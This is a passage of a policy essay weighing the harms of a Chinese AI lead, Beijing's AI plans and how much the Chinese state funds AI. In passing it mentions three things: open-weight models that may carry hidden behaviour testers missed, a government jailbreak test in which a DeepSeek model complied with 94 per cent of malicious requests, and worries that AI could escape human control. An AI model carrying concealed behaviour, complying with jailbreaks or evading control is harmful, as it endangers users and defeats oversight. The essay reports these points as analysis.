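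We can only guess what Beijing would have done if it had had such a model five months before the US, but China would not need to change its behaviour to carry out the break-ins Anthropic fears. Probasco and colleagues cite two recent Chinese campaigns, Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, as evidence that China already monitors American telecommunications and could disrupt critical infrastructure. According to the Department of Defense, hackers with ties to the Chinese state were using AI by 2024 to scout networks and deceive people. The congressional investigators also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

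Models less advanced than the frontier can also do harm. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), someone used a Chinese-made hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026. An American lead gives defenders time to prepare for such attacks but does not prevent them.

### Repression at home and abroad

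China's use of AI for repression is well documented. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies combine facial recognition with biometric records and surveillance of communications. The PLA's files include requests for software to recognise people by their walk, tools to recover deleted data from phones and portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

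It is much less clear that a Chinese lead would make the repression worse. China built this system while American companies had the best general models. Language models could extend it, since they can read far more messages than human censors can, but a model a year behind the frontier can do that too. Some fear that AI will replace the police and soldiers a dictator needs, but that also depends on what AI can do, not on which country leads. A longer American lead might delay some of this by a year or two, which would matter to the people under surveillance. Stopping it would require keeping capable AI out of China, which a lead of 12 to 24 months would not do.

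The Department of Defense writes that China exports its "digital authoritarianism" to the rest of the world. It also describes an online influence network linked to China's Ministry of Public Security that spread a deepfake video of the Philippine president in 2024. Better models would probably make surveillance products and influence campaigns more effective. But a government that wants to watch its citizens can already buy adequate equipment, so the extra harm from a Chinese lead is hard to estimate.

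### Standards and dependence

Trump's AI Action Plan says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards." The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei. In 2012, congressional investigators warned that Huawei's network equipment was a threat, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it and similar equipment.

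American companies have begun to adopt Chinese AI for similar reasons. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, have used Chinese open-weight models for work such as customer support and coding. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommend combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen add that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models.

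But Beijing cannot switch off a model that a company has already downloaded. Airbnb told the investigators that it ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the US and had paid no Chinese developer. The company could still lose access to future versions, or a model could contain hidden behaviour that its testers missed. The chairmen also note that developers can rename and alter a Chinese model, so a buyer may not know that a product contains it.

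Users may also be able to switch models fairly easily. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) cite industry observers who think that users increasingly treat models as interchangeable and choose on cost and convenience, though they admit that companies may still find ways to keep their customers. Chinese models have spread because they are cheap and adaptable, even though they are not the best. A lead would matter more if the best model were Chinese and closed, because Beijing could then deny it to other countries as Washington now denies China chips.

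### Could a lead become decisive?

These harms are serious, but a country could recover from most of them. The claim that "there is no day after tomorrow" holds only if a country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in *Superintelligence* (2014) for "complete world domination." Mateusz, writing on the forum LessWrong about work done at Convergence Analysis, distinguishes two claims that advocates often conflate. The first is that AI could in principle give a state such an advantage, and the second is that a particular state could get it soon, under present conditions.

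The second claim holds only if AI improves very quickly, rivals are slow to copy it, and the leader can turn it into usable power before they catch up. Advocates expect the rapid improvement to come from automated AI research. Suppose a country's AI doubles in ability every T months and its rival follows the same path L months behind. The leader's AI is then 2^(L/T) times as capable as its rival's. If ability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI about 1.4 times as capable. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make it 64 times as capable. Nobody can measure ability on a single scale like this, but the formula shows why people who expect different rates of progress disagree about how much a lead of a few months matters.

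Arbel and Tokson doubt that the doublings would continue. Returns usually diminish as a technology matures, and each further improvement in a model has tended to multiply the computing power needed. They expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow self-improvement, and China may be better placed than the US to build power plants. Two months later, however, *Pacing the Frontier* warned that automated research could be close. Arbel and Tokson's objection is more convincing about where self-improvement will end than about how fast it will begin.

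Arbel and Tokson's evidence on copying is strong for products on public sale. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors learned where to put their effort just from knowing that o1 existed. Rivals also benefit from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through fraudulent accounts.

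A laboratory that wanted to dominate the world might not sell its best model, and then rivals could not distil it. They could still steal it, and the professors think AI companies are easier to steal from than nuclear weapons facilities. But a stolen model needs chips to run on. The professors themselves cite chipmaking, along with stealth aircraft, as a field in which leads have lasted for decades, because success depends on factories and on know-how that is hard to write down.

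Anthropic expects governments to field new capabilities within weeks, which is plausible for hacking software, but a new weapon also requires manufacturing, training and testing. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear weapons are not on networks that hackers or AI could easily disrupt, so even a large American advantage might not disarm China. The American arsenal would be a similar obstacle to a Chinese bid for dominance. Mateusz also notes that the US failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. Those failures are evidence that conquest is hard, but they are less useful for judging a conflict between two states that might threaten each other with destruction.

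The three conditions for a decisive advantage are linked, because AI that improved fast enough might also design the weapons, run the factories and protect its own secrets. If each condition had an even chance, the chance of all three would therefore be higher than the one in eight it would be if they were independent. This link is the main reason to take the possibility seriously despite the objections. Even a modest chance of permanent domination can outweigh every other harm from a Chinese lead.

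### Diffusion, and a race without a finish line

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks national power depends more on how widely a country uses a technology than on who invents it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies earlier industrial revolutions and argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses in almost every industry, through its whole economy, which takes decades. The usual explanation is that a country rises by dominating the newest industries.

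Germany led the world in chemicals at the end of the nineteenth century, yet the US became the leading industrial power. American firms had adopted machine tools and standardised manufacturing more widely, and they had more engineers who could use them. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but it never overtook the US, where computing spread further through the economy.

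If AI follows this pattern, a Chinese company could have the best model for a year without much effect on the balance of power. The US could also keep the best models and still lose ground if China used good models more widely. Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them, though its government now has a policy of pushing AI into every industry.

His theory explains slow changes in economic strength, so it gives little reassurance about a sudden wave of cyberattacks. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because it arrives over the internet and can do some of the work of the engineers whose scarcity slowed earlier technologies. The PLA's difficulties suggest institutions will still cause delays, at least in armies.

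Arbel and Tokson also see no finish line and object to the idea of winning. They argue that a lasting military victory would require one country to conquer the other, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They ask politicians who want to win to say whether this is what they mean.

The point that AI competition has no finish line is a good answer to "whoever wins AI, wins", but it does not refute Prasad and Welch or Anthropic. They agree with it and think a country can still suffer badly while it is behind. Arbel and Tokson concede that an American lead is worth having, but they value it like a lead in any other major industry, as a benefit that a government weighs against the harm from weak regulation.

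### How many months would matter?

On the decisive-advantage view, a lead of a few months could determine the outcome if it came while AI was rapidly improving itself, but the same lead a year earlier might matter little. On Ding's theory, a few months' lead at the frontier is almost irrelevant, because the advantage comes from being years ahead in how widely firms and public services use AI.

If the race has no finish line, the effect of a Chinese lead depends on the capability. Suppose one country gets a capability L months before the other and takes a months to field it, while the other takes b months. The first country then has sole use of it for L + b − a months. If China led by six months but took 24 months to field something that the US could field in 18, China would have no period of sole use. For hacking tools, which both sides might field in weeks, a six-month lead would give China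 about six months of sole use. If a slowdown caused the US to lose its lead, the danger would therefore be greatest in cyber operations, unless defenders could get ahead in some other way.

### Would an American lead be safe?

Critics reply that the US would be dangerous with such power too. Mateusz notes that the case for racing assumes it would be good for the US to gain a decisive strategic advantage, an assumption advocates seldom defend separately. Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, where Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that AI will obey the government that owns it.

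Anthropic answers that somebody will lead, and that the responsibility should rest with elected governments. Voters can remove a president, and courts and newspapers can expose abuses, while the Chinese Communist Party faces no comparable check and already uses AI against its own citizens. Anthropic also thinks Chinese laboratories are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. In a US government test using a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These percentages measure how easily people can misuse a model, but they do not show that American companies would keep control of a superintelligence.

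The comparison with the Party is fair but incomplete, because the rest of the world would have to live under American dominance without a vote in American elections. Americans are not entirely safe either, as Katzke and Futerman's warning of a coup suggests. An American president depends on officials and soldiers, who can refuse an illegal order, and AI that could replace them would weaken that check.

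## What has China's leadership committed itself to?

Beijing publishes long, detailed technology plans, which can help test the prediction that China will keep building AI whatever the US does. But it is hard to know how reliably the plans indicate what China will do.

### The 2017 plan

China's State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. It described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and set goals for three dates, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives as follows:

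| By | State of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and uses lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading, with China the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

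The State Council also wanted civilian AI research to be used in military command, decision-making and equipment. It acknowledged China's weaknesses, including in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

American officials have quoted the 2030 goal ever since, but it is loosely defined. Its numerical targets measure the size of an industry, and Chinese officials have some discretion over which companies count. None of the plan's three goals is to build a particular system, such as an AI that matches the human mind. The technical priorities included swarm intelligence and brain-inspired computing, but the breakthrough of the next few years came from large language models, developed mostly by American companies. The plan was a better guide to how much Beijing cared about AI than to what Chinese engineers would build.

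### Xi's speech and AI Plus

On 25 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi Jinping spoke about AI at a study session of the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Communist Party. It was the Politburo's second study session on AI, after one in 2018. State media published a summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi told officials to "persist in being self-reliant" and to be "strongly oriented toward applications". Self-reliance is Beijing's policy of making key technologies at home so that foreign governments cannot cut them off, and Xi applied it to high-end chips and the basic software that AI runs on. He said China needed breakthroughs in theory and methods to "win superiority in the field of AI". He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges".

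State media edit such summaries to tell officials across the country what the leadership expects of them. The text is therefore a fair guide to what those officials will do next, but weak evidence of what Xi privately believes about AI.

Four months later the State Council turned the emphasis on applications into targets. In its "AI Plus" guidelines (CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation*, 2025), it told ministries and provinces to work AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. More than 70 per cent of the country should adopt AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China should become an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

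These percentages are easier to reach than they look, because the smart devices include phones, cars, home appliances and wearables. China could get a long way towards 90 per cent as people replaced their old phones, with little change in how factories or hospitals work. The guidelines also cover the supply of AI. They support research on new model designs, AI chips and very large computing clusters, and they promise state capital and government purchasing.

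*Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, treats AI Plus as a continuation of the 2017 plan. The ambition is the same, but the measure of progress has changed from the size of the AI industry to the number of people who use its products.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

In March 2026, China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. The new plan also has a separate section on AI Plus.

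The plan's division of its targets into binding and non-binding is better evidence of its priorities than a count of mentions. The translation in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* lists 20 headline indicators. The eight binding ones cover schooling, carbon emissions, clean energy, air, water, forests, grain and energy supply. No indicator measures AI. The closest are growth in research spending of more than 7 per cent a year and a rise in the core digital industries from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent of GDP, and neither is binding.

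The government uses its most forceful language about technology for what China has trouble making. It promises "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) describes these measures as support for a bid to lead in AI. The government's text applies them to these six fields and lists AI in the next passage, among the frontier technologies in which China will "strengthen strategic technology deployment". The difference is small in practice because AI needs chips, but it suggests that Beijing worries more about being cut off from foreign technology than about falling behind in AI models.

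The plan still includes many measures on AI. Beijing intends to connect the country's data centres into one computing network, develop AI chips, study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and encourage work on agents and robots. The plan also mentions "exploring pathways towards general AI", a phrase that has itself prompted debate.

### Controls on Chinese AI going abroad

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. According to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the proposal would ban the export of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or central government work, and of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national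 data. It would restrict the export of design techniques for some stacked AI chips.

The draft would not restrict most of the trade. Chinese companies could still sell access to their models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that one purpose was to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write and alter malicious software on their own. The comment period closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out.

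Beijing would probably not guard its AI if it expected to lose interest in the technology. The Chinese analysts in Global Times say that China used to rely on imported technology and now exports it too, so it has something to protect. But the exemptions show that Beijing still wants the rest of the world to use Chinese models. That could change, since Beijing has reportedly discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and AsiaOne says these limits might extend to unreleased models.

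### How a plan becomes action

Most of these documents contain more aspiration than instruction. They acquire force as they move down through the government.

Ministries are the first to add detail to the leadership's plans. The 2017 plan set up an office in the science ministry to carry it out, and that December the industry ministry published a three-year action plan with measurable goals, which appears in DigiChina's *Translation*. The same happened with AI Plus. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* includes a goal of selecting 1,000 model enterprises, and the planning commission and the energy regulator issued their own version for the energy industry.

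Each province must submit its development plan to the central planning authority, which checks it against the national plan. The province must then guide the plans of its cities and counties. A new Law on National Development Planning gives this system a firmer legal basis. Jernite, Chen and colleagues explain in *China's AI Policies* that fiscal, monetary and industrial policy must be consistent with the five-year plan, and that central government money goes first to the projects the plan names.

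Officials have personal reasons to comply, because the Party decides who gets promoted. Under the 15th plan, the Party will appoint officials mainly for their political commitment and assess their performance more precisely. This pressure gets officials to build, but it can also lead them to build the wrong things. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to hit their targets, often without checking whether the grid could power them or anyone needed them. The new plan's call for "orderly" construction is partly an attempt to stop this.

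State-owned companies respond to the government as their shareholder. Supervisory commissions hold the government's stakes and influence the companies' strategy. State-owned companies also invest in joint funds with private companies.

Private companies, which make most of China's leading models, mainly respond to incentives. In the same forum, Charles Sun of Yale describes a finance ministry proposal to treat domestic products as 20 per cent cheaper when officials compare bids. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final because public-sector customers had come to expect it. Sun says the state "is not directing firms to build specific models", but has made it easy to do what the state wants and risky to misread what that is.

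People are most likely to act on a promise in a Chinese plan when their budget or promotion depends on it. Budgets or promotions do depend on the promises about data centres, domestic chips and the adoption of AI. It is much less clear that they depend on progress towards general intelligence, which has no target, date or responsible ministry in these documents.

### Did Made in China 2025 work?

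Made in China 2025 is the best test of such plans because its deadline has passed. The State Council launched it in May 2015 to move ten industries into making more advanced products. Chinese suppliers were to provide 40 per cent of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. An expert committee added a roadmap with targets for individual products.

Electric cars did far better than planned. The roadmap aimed for Chinese brands to sell three million electric and plug-in hybrid cars a year by 2025, and by 2024 customers in China were buying more than ten million a year, most of them from Chinese brands. Chinese makers of industrial robots fell somewhat short of their target of 70 per cent of the home market, with 57 per cent in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The C919 airliner, which was supposed to help Chinese aircraft win a tenth of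 the home market, entered service only in 2023, with engines from a French-American company.

Chips were the worst failure. Analysts usually took the 70 per cent target to apply to them, but the research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China, many of them foreign-owned, made only about 17 per cent of the chips the country used in 2021. The broad American export controls began in October 2022, so they cannot have caused that shortfall.

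In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* checked more than 260 of the plan's targets and found that China had met 86 per cent. That tally gives easy and hard targets equal weight, but for AI the missed chip target matters more than dozens of successes elsewhere.

Under American pressure, China dropped the name "Made in China 2025" but kept the policy. The Trump administration cited the plan in 2018 to justify tariffs on Chinese goods. Chinese officials then stopped talking about it, and Premier Li Keqiang left it out of his annual report to the legislature in March 2019. The trade agreement of January 2020 left China's industrial subsidies largely untouched. All ten of the plan's industries, including ships, high-speed trains, farm machinery, new drugs, machine tools and chips, appear again in the 15th Five-Year Plan under other headings.

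China can also do more than its plans call for. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins notes in the DigiChina forum that China added 55 gigawatts of solar power in 2021 and 315 in 2025. He still calls the new plan's climate sections conservative, and says that Chinese clean-energy plans have tended to "under promise, over deliver". Other goals reappear because China hasn't met them. Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations, notes that the 2021 plan called for companies to play a bigger part in innovation, and that the new one devotes a chapter to it. He takes this as a tacit admission that the problem is getting worse.

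On this record, a Chinese plan is a good guide to which industries the government will keep supporting, but its dates and quantities are unreliable. Plans are least reliable where success depends on mastering a very difficult technology. One case cannot prove that Beijing never changes course, and Beijing dropped its zero-Covid policy within weeks in December 2022. But zero-Covid had become very damaging at home, and supporting advanced industry has not yet done enough harm to cause a similar reversal.

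### General intelligence or useful AI?

Analysts disagree about which AI goal Beijing would keep pursuing. Some think it is trying to build general intelligence, as the American laboratories are. Others think it mainly wants to spread useful AI through the economy.

The official texts mostly support the second reading. AI Plus sets dates and percentages for adoption but none for general intelligence. The writer Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum that the government's 2026 work report did not mention general intelligence and that the five-year plan gave it a modest place. She also thinks the plan's term is better translated as "general-purpose AI", meaning a tool with many uses rather than a machine with a human-like mind. In her view, Beijing considers general intelligence worth some research but does not want Chinese AI to depend on it.

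The translation argument is weaker than it seems. Chinese researchers and companies use the same term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, for what Americans call AGI. The Politburo used it in April 2023, when it told officials to attach importance to developing the technology, and the Beijing city government published measures to promote AGI the following month. Costigan herself mentions that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has publicly said he wants to build AGI.

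More evidence for the first reading appears outside the five-year plan's chapters on AI, in an instruction under brain science to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". William Hannas and colleagues at CSET argued in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025) that many leading Chinese scientists doubt language models will lead to general intelligence, and that the state supports other routes to it. If they are right, Americans who look only for a Chinese copy of OpenAI could miss part of the effort. Still, the instruction is one clause in an item that also covers treatments for brain disease. It looks like a research programme, and nothing in the item suggests a crash project.

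Chorzempa warns against overstating the contrast with America. Much like the American AI Action Plan, the Chinese plan contains military metaphors and language about winning the "strategic initiative", and both governments want faster development as well as wider use. Chinese companies are also reacting to the most advanced American models. AsiaOne reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions.

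Official documents are limited evidence of what China's leaders intend. A government that wanted to build superintelligence first might keep quiet about it, so finding few official statements on the subject is only weak evidence that China has no such project. The leaders may also be concentrating on applications because they lack the advanced chips to compete at the frontier, and they might choose differently if they had more.

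The texts best support the view that the government's priorities are adoption and self-reliance, and that it wants to keep general intelligence open as an option and is happy for companies to pursue it. The government plans to study whether the largest computing clusters are feasible, which would be surprising if its leaders thought the next two years would be decisive.

### What this means for the prediction

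On either reading, China will continue developing AI, and none of the targets described here depends on what the US does. The 2017 plan came well before the American chip controls, so China's ambition cannot simply be a reaction to them. But American actions have probably affected the direction of that ambition. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in the DigiChina forum that Beijing drafted its previous five-year plan before the main controls, and that the new plan is much more explicit about bottlenecks and control of critical technologies. The controls seem to have strengthened the case for self-reliance inside the Chinese government, as one would expect in a security dilemma.

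The two readings differ most on what China might be willing to limit. If Beijing is seeking general intelligence, a unilateral American slowdown would give it a chance to catch up where it mattered most, and it would want a great deal in return for slowing down too. If it mainly wants adoption, it would give up less by limiting only the most powerful models, because Chinese factories, schools and hospitals could keep using their existing models. Beijing would be much more likely to refuse an agreement that restricted AI Plus or China's efforts to make its own chips.

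Even then, the American advocates would be partly right. Agents that most of the population can rely on will need better models than today's, so a policy of adoption also pushes Chinese laboratories to improve theirs. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. A country running a marathon has less reason to panic if it is a few months behind, but it still has no reason to stop, and Rapley does not expect Beijing to slow down because Americans are frightened of their own models.

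## How much does the Chinese state spend on AI, and how?

The Chinese government publishes no total for its spending on AI, and the figures that circulate abroad measure different things. Some are forecasts of total public and private investment over several years. Others are amounts that a fund's backers have promised to contribute over time. Very few are counts of money that companies have received.

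### Guidance funds

Much of the money moves through government guidance funds, which are state-sponsored investment funds that put public and outside money into favoured industries. A typical fund is a partnership in which state-owned companies and state banks invest alongside a government agency. The agency manages the fund, contributes tax revenue or the proceeds of land sales, and can veto investments. The fund can buy shares in a company directly, but more often it puts money into other funds, whose managers choose the companies. Beraja, Peng and colleagues found in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024) that 73 per cent of the money takes this indirect route.

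Guidance funds matter more now because other investors have withdrawn. Foreign investors left as relations with the US worsened, and Beijing's 2021 crackdown on technology companies hurt private investment. In 2024 state-owned capital made up 82 per cent of new contributions to Chinese venture funds, according to Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. By the end of that year the guidance funds had been promised 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) for all industries. Excluding the funds for infrastructure partnerships, the total was 6.44 trillion yuan, well short of the 10.39 trillion target.

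The national venture capital guidance fund, launched in December 2025, has 100 billion yuan of government capital (Yicai's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*), although news reports often put its size at 1 trillion. The finance ministry is raising the government's share by selling long-term bonds, according to The Edge Singapore. The central fund invests in three regional funds, which invest in smaller funds, which buy shares in companies. Officials expect more than 600 of these smaller funds, and they want local governments, state companies, banks and private investors to add money at each level. The total reaches 1 trillion yuan only if these other investors contribute nine yuan for every yuan from the central government. In February 2026 the science ministry still called the 1 trillion figure an "estimated total scale" (Xinhua's *China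 ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026)).

The three regional funds' registered capital is also smaller than the amount announced. The planning agency valued them at over 50 billion yuan each, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025). The registered contributions were 29.6, 47.1 and 45.05 billion yuan, about 122 billion in total, according to GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025). Registered capital is money that partners have committed, and they can usually pay it in over several years.

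AI is only one of the fund's fields, which also include quantum technology, biomedicine and aerospace. The fund has a 20-year life and must put at least 70 per cent of its capital into young companies. At launch it had only preliminary investment agreements, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). The regional funds have since signed more than 25 deals, by Wang's count, but she does not say how much of the money went to AI.

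The National AI Industry Investment Fund is smaller but specialises in AI. The industry and finance ministries set it up in January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip controls. It has 60 billion yuan to invest in young companies that work on computing power, algorithms, data and applications, including robots. That figure, too, is the size of the fund rather than the amount it has spent.

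### The Big Fund and the problem of double counting

China's best-known guidance fund is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which buys shares in chipmakers such as SMIC and in companies that make their equipment and materials. It started in 2014, with money mainly from the finance ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank. The first phase had 138.7 billion yuan, the second (2019) had 204 billion and the third (2024) has 344 billion.

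The Big Fund's third phase alone is roughly the size of the $52.7 billion that the US CHIPS Act set aside for semiconductors. But much of the American money is grants, while the Big Fund buys shares it can later sell, so the final cost to the Chinese state could be much lower, and the state could even make a profit. The fund also pays for many chips unrelated to AI.

The 344 billion yuan in the third phase and the 60 billion in the AI fund can't simply be added together, because any money the third Big Fund put into the AI fund would be counted twice. Cao reports in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* that the AI fund is a joint venture between the third Big Fund and a state-backed manager, Guozhi Investment. If the Big Fund contributed 30 billion yuan, the two funds together have 374 billion, not 404 billion. If it contributed nearly all of the AI fund's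 money, the total is barely more than 344 billion.

Double counting gets worse as money passes from fund to fund and then to a company. If the AI fund invests 1 billion yuan of Big Fund money in a company, adding up the Big Fund, the AI fund and the company's fundraising counts the same billion three times. There are even more chances to double count with the national venture fund, which has regional funds and hundreds of smaller ones. The only safe method is to count the money once, when it reaches a company.

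### Research budgets, bank loans and public purchases

The government also pays for research directly. The 2025 budget set aside 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology, up 95.9 billion from the year before, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). The total covers every field of science, and the budget has no separate line for AI. Beraja and colleagues cite an estimate that the government spent up to $10 billion on AI research and development in 2018, but note that precise figures are hard to get.

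State banks lend to technology companies, and regulators have pressed them to lend more to small ones. At the end of 2024 small technology companies owed 3.27 trillion yuan, 21.2 per cent more than a year earlier. That figure covers all technology, not just AI, and borrowers must repay the loans. The state's contribution is the discount on the interest, plus any losses when borrowers default. If banks charged these companies one percentage point less than the market rate, the discount would be worth about 33 billion yuan a year.

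By buying from companies, the state gives them revenue without taking a stake in them. Beraja and colleagues put government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year. They also cite earlier research, some of it their own, in which government orders for facial recognition stimulated innovation. State-owned companies are large buyers too, especially the telecoms operators, which buy chips and servers for their data centres. In May 2026 nine types of Chinese AI chip passed an official security review, which made it easier for buyers with strict security requirements to choose them.

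### Data centres and cheap power

China has plenty of wind and solar power in the west, but most of its computing demand is in the east. The government therefore encourages companies to build data centres near the power and is linking those centres to the coast. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that China's AI computing capacity had reached 2,185 exaflops by June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. A national platform sells computing time from many providers and has more than 10,000 business users.

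Local governments cut costs further through subsidies that are not counted in the size of any fund. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had reduced electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Some cities also give AI start-ups vouchers towards the cost of renting computing power.

In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State telecoms companies would run most of the centres, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology. Government bonds and state funds would supply most of the money. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the discussions were still at an early stage.

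Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that the figure was 18 months old. In January 2025 Shen Zhulin of the National Data Administration had predicted that data infrastructure would attract about 400 billion yuan a year in direct investment, or 2 trillion over five years (Fan, *National data infra design underway*, 2025). The matching totals suggest a common origin, but Shen was forecasting investment, while Bloomberg described a mainly state-funded programme that did not include spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent.

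In July 2026 the planning agency gave a forecast twice as large, predicting 4 trillion yuan of direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. Its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said that computing relied mainly on investment by enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The 4 trillion yuan is therefore a forecast for the whole industry rather than a government budget.

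### Where the $184 billion comes from

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that guidance funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The figure comes from Beraja and colleagues, who traced investments to the companies that received them, so it is closer to money spent than any other figure here.

The estimate depends on a very broad definition of AI. The researchers counted a company as an AI firm if its business description in the official register contained any of a list of keywords, which included "machine learning" but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million companies qualified, and 9,623 of them received government venture money. These could include a maker of factory machinery that spent the money on a new building. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* mistakenly describes the money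 as going to 1.4 million firms.

Beraja and colleagues also describe the $912 billion figure for government funds across all industries inconsistently, calling it the funds' capital in one passage and the amount invested in another. The difference matters because a fund can hold capital for years before investing it.

The $184 billion also misses most of the recent boom, since the data end in 2023, before the third Big Fund and the AI fund existed. Even if all of it had been invested since 2015, when this kind of investment began to grow steadily, it would average about $20 billion a year. Stanford HAI reasonably uses the total to warn that private investment figures understate China's effort. But a 24-year total is not comparable to the $285.9 billion of private money that went into American AI in 2025 alone.

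Another popular statistic is the number of Chinese AI deals that include government-linked investors. It rose from fewer than 10 a year before 2018 to more than 140 in 2025, according to *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, an analysis by Tng and George (2026) for the data company PitchBook. The count does not measure how much these investors invested, and it probably misses a lot of state money. Beraja and colleagues found more than 20,000 government investments in AI firms between 2000 and 2023. About a fifth were direct, or roughly 170 a year on average, which is more than PitchBook found even in 2025. The state is clearly more active than it was, but PitchBook's figures are a poor guide to how active it is.

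| Figure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 60 billion yuan (January 2025) | National AI fund, partly from the third Big Fund | Committed; little known about spending |
| 344 billion yuan (2024) | Third Big Fund, for all kinds of chips | Registered |
| 100 billion yuan (December 2025) | Central money in the national venture fund, for many industries | Committed |
| 1 trillion yuan | The same fund with all the outside money officials hope for | Announced |
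| 1.24 trillion yuan (2025) | Government budget for all science and technology | Budgeted for one year |
| 2 trillion yuan (June 2026) | National data-centre network over five years | Reported, under discussion |
| 4 trillion yuan (July 2026) | Investment in computing networks, mostly by enterprises, 2026–30 | Forecast |
| $184 billion | Government venture money in AI firms, 2000–2023 | Invested, on a broad definition of AI |

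### How well does the state invest?

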